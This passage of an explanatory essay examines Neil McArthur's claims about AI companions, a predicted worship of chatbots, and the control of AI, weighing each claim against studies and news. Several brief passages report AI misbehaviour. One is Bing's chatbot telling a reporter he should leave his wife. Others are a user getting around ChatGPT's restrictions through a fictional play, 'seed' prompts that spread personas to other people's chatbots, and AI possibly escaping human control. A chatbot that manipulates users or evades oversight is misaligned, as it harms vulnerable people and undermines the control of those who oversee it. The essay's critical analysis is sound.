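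Neither Lanier nor McArthur could prove his case in 2025, and McArthur accepted that there was "little data to support either side of the debate". They disagreed about what to assume in the meantime. Lanier wanted people to expect the worst, while McArthur, who starts from a right to choose, puts the burden of proof on those who would interfere.

### What studies have found

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But at the same intensity, those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, with a standardized coefficient of −0.48. The difference was larger among people who confided more in the bots. This last result is less certain because it disappeared when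 the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated main purpose.

The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) presented it in August as showing that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. A survey taken at one time cannot show that, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion and tell it their troubles, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The university also linked heavy use to poor well-being among people with few close ties, but in the paper's regressions, heavy use in general went with higher well-being, and this link was stronger for these people.

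Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), one of two studies that followed people for a year, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated. This effect did not appear on a broader measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn urged caution because the analysis was exploratory. They also found that people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more. That finding is awkward for McArthur, who had cited an early study in which loneliness played no measurable role in the desire for an AI relationship.

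Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about twelve months later. How much people used the bots at the start was not directly associated with their later well-being, and the indirect associations through continued use were small (−0.02 to −0.03). At the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots also spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so this could also mean that people with less company talk to chatbots more.

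Experiments are better evidence of cause. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only texting a student reduced loneliness, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the bot improved students' mood afterward but didn't reduce loneliness any more than the diary did. The researchers found no sign that the bot made anyone lonelier.

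In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study found no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or human relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

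In a larger trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Those who used it longest each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. The researchers did assign the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, and in one version of the paper they report no significant effects from these conditions.

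The trials by Kirk and colleagues, with 3,534 people in all, raise a problem for McArthur's principle. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, and some participants talked to it every weekday for four weeks. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the warm versions still left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. In 2024 McArthur said that people use AI companions because they are fun and improve their lives. If people can go on wanting a companion that they enjoy less and less, continued use is weaker evidence of benefit than he assumed, and users would have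 to know about this effect to give informed consent.

The clearest sign of harm came from an experiment in which most participants had used AI chiefly for productivity rather than companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they started using AI again. Some participants said that during the break they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If that explains the result, the convenience of AI threatens human contact at least as much as romance with AI does.

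There is also evidence of benefits. People who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to go through with it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Fortune (2026) mentions that a New York pilot programme with nearly 1,000 older adults reported a decline in loneliness, though a pilot is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, most participants thought the relationship was good for them, but one of them had stopped taking medication and left therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in AI romances, suggests that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state the user is already in, good or bad.

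The harmful effects are small or uncertain, so they don't look like the degradation Lanier feared. But the trials give little support to McArthur's description of these relationships as beneficial and healthy, at least for loneliness. He did not need that claim, because his own principle allows people to do things that are no good for them, as long as they understand the risks and harm no one else.

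Most of these studies are of adults, so they provide little evidence about the young users he wanted safeguards for. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

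## What does he say about AI worship and the control of AI?

In March 2023, McArthur predicted that people would soon worship chatbots and argued that society should welcome these new religions. He made the full case in a preprint, *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* (McArthur, 2023), and published a shorter version for general readers, *Gods in the machine*, in The Conversation.

A month earlier, Microsoft had released a version of its search engine Bing with a chat mode. In an exchange with Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, the chatbot produced messages saying that it was tired of its rules, wanted to be alive and loved him, and that he should leave his wife. McArthur considers such signs of consciousness illusory. He uses the term "apparent consciousness" for cases where an AI seems conscious, whether or not it is, and he thinks the appearance alone can have a huge psychological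 effect. Some people were already convinced that chatbots were conscious. Google had fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, in 2022 for claiming that its chatbot was sentient, and a user of Reddit's Bing forum thought Bing "infinitely more self-aware than a dog".

### Why a chatbot might seem divine

People think dogs are conscious but do not worship them, so McArthur needs another reason to expect AI worship. His reason is awe, which he says is at the root of much religious experience. He lists five features of chatbots that people associate with gods and prophets. A chatbot seems to know almost everything, and it can produce poems, music and art almost instantly. It has no pain, hunger or sexual desire. It guides people who bring it their problems, and it is immortal. In the 2024 University of Manitoba podcast, he added mystery, since even the people who build AI do not know exactly how it works.

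Programmers in Silicon Valley had told the sociologist Stef Aupers similar things in 2001, as he recalls in The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*. They said that complex software felt alive, and one designer predicted that people would bargain with artificial intelligences as their ancestors had bargained with spirits.

Immortality is the weakest item on the list. The day after Roose's transcript was published, Ars Technica reported that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the Bing chatbot, and McArthur himself cites that report.

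He also expects chatbots to recruit followers. He attributes Bing's declarations of love to the romantic stories in its training data, which also includes many stories about prophets and gods who demand allegiance. Chatbots can also write scripture. When ChatGPT responded to his theological questions with a disclaimer that it had no beliefs, he asked it to write a play about a prophet with a new theology, and it did. The play, which he prints as an appendix, shows how easily users get around restrictions. But it is poor support for his prediction that chatbots will give "original and sophisticated" answers, because the prophet reveals the familiar idea that the Divine is love and is present in every living thing.

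Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, discusses a similar way of thinking about gods in Farsight's *Deus in Machina*. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded a church for AI, had argued that an AI that can do everything a god can do is essentially a god. Singler says religious believers would find this ridiculous, because nobody can create a god. She takes no side, and points out that people who think humans have always invented their gods have little reason to object. Her point doesn't contradict McArthur's forecast, which is about what some people will believe.

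### A religion without priests

McArthur predicts that "everyone will be a prophet". The American revivalist Charles Finney described an experience in 1821 in which he seemed to meet Christ face to face, but someone who worships a chatbot could talk to it at any hour and show other people the conversation. Followers would gather online, at first without churches or schools. Since nobody would have special access to the god, no priesthood would form, and influence would go to those who interpreted the chatbot's output well. Different chatbots give different answers, and the same one changes its answers over time, so doctrines would multiply. McArthur also imagines a gentler faith based on awe at AI in general, similar to the reverence some people feel for nature.

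He offers Hinduism as a precedent for a religion with many doctrines and no strict hierarchy. The comparison is only about organisation, and a tradition's tolerance of diversity does not seem to guarantee that it will accept an AI deity. Hindu participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) did not reject all images of deities, but several objected to AI that simulates a divine encounter on demand. One said such states come only after years of discipline and devotion.

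McArthur thinks QAnon may be a better analogy. This American conspiracy movement holds that Satan-worshipping child abusers control the government and the media. It spread through internet forums and took Donald Trump as its leader, although he did not openly acknowledge the role.

### How many followers?

McArthur admits that the size of these religions is very hard to estimate, but he gives an illustration. If a billion people use chatbots and 0.05% of them come to worship one, that makes 500,000 worshippers, which is roughly the number of followers he gives for Scientology.

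McArthur's calculation shows that even a tiny share of a huge number of users is a lot of people. But he has no evidence for the 0.05% figure, and seems to have chosen it because the result matches Scientology's total. If one user in a million became a worshipper, there would be 1,000 worshippers. He also counts the followers of rival chatbots together, though by his own account they would disagree about which AI is divine.

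His other figure is too high. He writes that 14% of Americans are QAnon believers, "around 47 million people", which is 14% of the whole US population. But the survey behind it, PRRI's *Understanding QAnon’s Connection to American Politics, Religion, and Media Consumption*, sampled only adults, 5,625 of them, in March 2021. The 2020 census counted about 258 million adults, so 14% would be about 36 million people. PRRI's founder, Robert P. Jones, gave an even lower figure, about 30 million for a slightly larger share of 15%, according to Spectrum News 13 (2021).

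Even the corrected number is a poor measure of a religion's size. PRRI counted people as believers if they completely or mostly agreed with three statements about the child abusers, a coming "storm" and the possible need for violence. Someone can agree with all three in an online survey without joining or worshipping anything.

### The risks

McArthur admits that his choice of QAnon as a model is "hardly comforting". A chatbot might tell its followers to do something dangerous, or they might read an innocent reply as a command. Its designers could then restrict it, but believers who suddenly lost their source of revelation might suffer badly or even attack the designers. He cites the distress of Replika's users when the company changed its chatbots. He also expects endless disputes within and between sects, which could lead to wider disorder.

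Private companies would own the AIs that people worship, and McArthur thinks they could deliberately exploit believers. Worshippers would hand over personal data without hesitation and be unusually open to advertising. A company could get them to buy its products, lobby for laws it wants, vote for its preferred candidates or intimidate its critics. It would also know who the worshippers were from their conversations with the AI. In a country that persecutes religious minorities, a leak, a hack or a government demand for that information could put them in danger.

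Churches, as well as companies, may be offenders. In Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026), a writer describes asking "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot created by the Redeemed Christian Church of God, about congregations in Coventry. The bot asked for his name, email address and phone number, and kept insisting after he declined.

### Equal treatment for a god with an owner

McArthur wants companies to stop their chatbots from generating openly dangerous doctrines and to protect users' privacy, but not to disable every function that might give rise to a religion. He argues that bans would fail because users get around safeguards and companies can move to permissive countries. He also thinks bans could do harm, because he believes religious violence very often results from attempts at suppression. Above all, he thinks AI worship would give people meaning and community as many older faiths decline. He recommends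 optimism until there is evidence that the new religions are more destructive than existing ones, which have "set the bar pretty high".

He argues that liberal states are already neutral about where religions come from and what they teach. They act against calls for violence but leave the religion itself alone. His model is the US Internal Revenue Service, which decides whether churches qualify for tax exemption. By his account, it checks whether an organisation's beliefs are sincere and its practices are legal and consistent with clearly defined public policy. He considers these tests sensible for AI religions too. However, they require an organisation that can apply, and he expects AI worshippers to be scattered and to have no formal authorities.

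McArthur sees no legal basis for treating worship of an AI differently from worship of a person or an abstract deity. But an AI differs from an abstract deity because a company can reprogram it. A living guru is a closer parallel, since he can change his teaching to enrich himself and his followers are still free to believe him. His followers know whose words they are hearing, though, whereas a company could adjust a chatbot's answers without telling anyone, and worshippers could not distinguish a revelation from an advertisement. McArthur's principle of respecting adults' choices would not cover this case, because it requires that adults know when a chatbot is manipulating them.

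He responds by separating the believers from the company. Believers should have the same rights as anyone else, and regulators should make sure that companies do not deliberately exploit them or let chatbots incite violence. This works reasonably well as long as the company and the church are different bodies. If a company ran its own church, any rule about its product would also be a rule about scripture. Even when they are separate, neutrality protects the right to worship a chatbot without settling what its owner may do to it. A regulator who orders a change to the chatbot also changes the god for everyone who worships it. McArthur sees that this could cause anguish, but he doesn't discuss whether believers should have any say in it.

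The anthropologist Webb Keane is more suspicious of the worship itself. In Bernstein's *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, a New York Times article from early 2026, Keane argues that people who treat AI as divine make the companies selling it more powerful. He also doubts that a chatbot can deliver the "hard truths" of a traditional prophet, because the user starts every conversation and the chatbot is there to serve. McArthur would answer that outsiders have no reason to rank the meaning people find in AI below the meaning they find elsewhere. That is a fair reply about tolerance, but it doesn't address Keane's point that worship gives the companies more power, which applies even when the worshippers are sincere.

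### Have the sects appeared?

In The Conversation, McArthur expected sects devoted to AI to emerge within "the next few years, or perhaps even months". At least one, Levandowski's church Way of the Future, had been founded before he made this forecast. Aupers dates it to 2017, while Chereș, Groza and colleagues date it to 2015 in *Prompts and Prayers* and describe it as short-lived. Bernstein wrote in 2026 as though it still existed.

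*Anden i maskinen*, a July 2026 article in the Swedish magazine Fokus, named Way of the Future, Theta Noir and the Church of Molt as new movements that worship AI. Aupers describes Theta Noir as trusting AI to save humanity from all evil. The Church of Molt's religion, Crustafarianism, comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Hyde (2026) writes in *Prophet bots* that the agents seem to have created the religion themselves. McArthur had predicted that people would worship AI, but he had not predicted that AI agents would create a religion.

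Spiralism fits his description much better. The software engineer Adele Lopez gave it that name after looking through hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). Users would report having "awakened" a conscious persona in a chatbot, then post its mystical manifestos about spirals and recursion. Many also shared "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and set up online groups. Lopez found almost no trace of this pattern before January 2025 and a sudden rise that April, mostly among users of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model.

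Spiralism offers direct online contact with a seemingly higher being, and a chatbot wrote its texts and helped recruit its followers. Cult experts note that it has no leader, according to Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online*. McArthur described this form two years in advance, which is impressive. It is less clear whether Spiralists worship anything. Lopez calls the ideology "quasi-religious" but is unsure how much of it Spiralists share, and she found that users often treated the persona as a lover, friend or brother. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes the movement as still niche.

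Lopez also noticed that users save "spores", files that define a persona, so they can revive it later, and that they often move personas to another company's model. An owner's control over a chatbot god is therefore less complete than McArthur assumed, although the revived persona still runs on some company's product.

Scholars have not shown that AI worship is common. Chereș and colleagues collected 2,051 Reddit texts and found recurring themes of salvation, prophecy and apocalypse. But they searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so their collection can't be used to estimate how many people think this way. They also searched for "I ask AI for life advice", which does not imply worship. Aupers, who takes the subject seriously, concedes that the evidence is "overly anecdotal" and that the beliefs have neither institutions nor established doctrines.

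Spiritual use of chatbots is far easier to find. Axios' *AI arrives at church* (2025) describes apps that write personalised prayers or hear confessions. In the podcast, McArthur mentioned one such app, Text with Jesus, which lets users talk to any character in the Bible but charges them to talk to Satan. These apps serve existing faiths. Other people take questions about grief or the meaning of life to an ordinary chatbot. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026) asks whether this could be the start of a new kind of religious movement, and cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. People can use chatbots in all these ways without thinking they are divine. KQED has also covered self-proclaimed prophets who report spiritual awakenings through chatbots, though a single prophet does not amount to a sect.

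Bernstein observes that people mostly talk to AI alone, without the shared excitement that the sociologist Émile Durkheim saw in communal worship. This counts against McArthur's hope that AI religion will bring people together, although the Spiralists did look for each other online. By late 2026, small groups had formed around AI, as McArthur predicted, but his figure of half a million worshippers was still a guess.

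### Controlling AI

In the preprint, McArthur sets aside the possibility that an AI might really acquire the power of a god. He writes that a conscious, superintelligent AI would attract many more worshippers, but that the question is too uncertain for him to say much useful about it. He hopes such an AI is "a long way off".

He took up the dangers of AI more directly in his teaching. UM Today's *Strange new tech world?* (2023) describes his new course, Technology, Ethics and the Law, as an upper-level seminar open to anyone who had taken philosophy, though the host of the 2024 podcast calls it a graduate course. The course covered whether AI might annihilate humanity, along with guaranteed incomes, computer hacking, gene editing and copyright in songs that imitate a singer's voice. McArthur said society could handle these issues if people thought about them in the right way, but would be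 "in big trouble" if it got them wrong.

In the podcast he agreed with "the doomsayers" that AI is powerful enough to escape human control. When the host asked what that would mean, he said that nobody can predict what a system smarter than people would do. He then said that people with bad intentions could use AI to make a bioweapon or take control of nuclear launch codes. He also mentioned the recent CrowdStrike failure, in which one company's software update disrupted airlines, and said that someone could use AI to cause such chaos on purpose. Limiting who can use a powerful model may prevent misuse, but it does not address the different danger of a system that acts against everyone's wishes, and he did not suggest a separate remedy for that.

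In general, he argued that governments should regulate AI. He said that companies seek profit, and that in a democracy it is the public's job to make sure they also serve the public good. He wanted caution and awareness rather than panic, because he believed AI would meet human needs if people shaped it that way.

In the podcast he was more hopeful about governments than in the preprint, where he doubted that any country or international body could regulate chatbots effectively. But he still expected some companies to sell chatbots without safeguards, which had been the reason for his doubt. He added that users dislike heavily restricted bots because they want them to be spontaneous. He didn't explain how regulation would overcome either problem.

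McArthur prefers to discuss what AI can do now, so parts of the interview soon became outdated. He said that AI could write a B-plus exam in a lower-level humanities course, but was "really bad at math" and "not going to innovate". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse* how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture is about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

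McArthur had already said in the same interview that anything a scholar wrote about AI three or four years earlier "would be completely useless", and that he was still working out how to do research in a field that changes every week.
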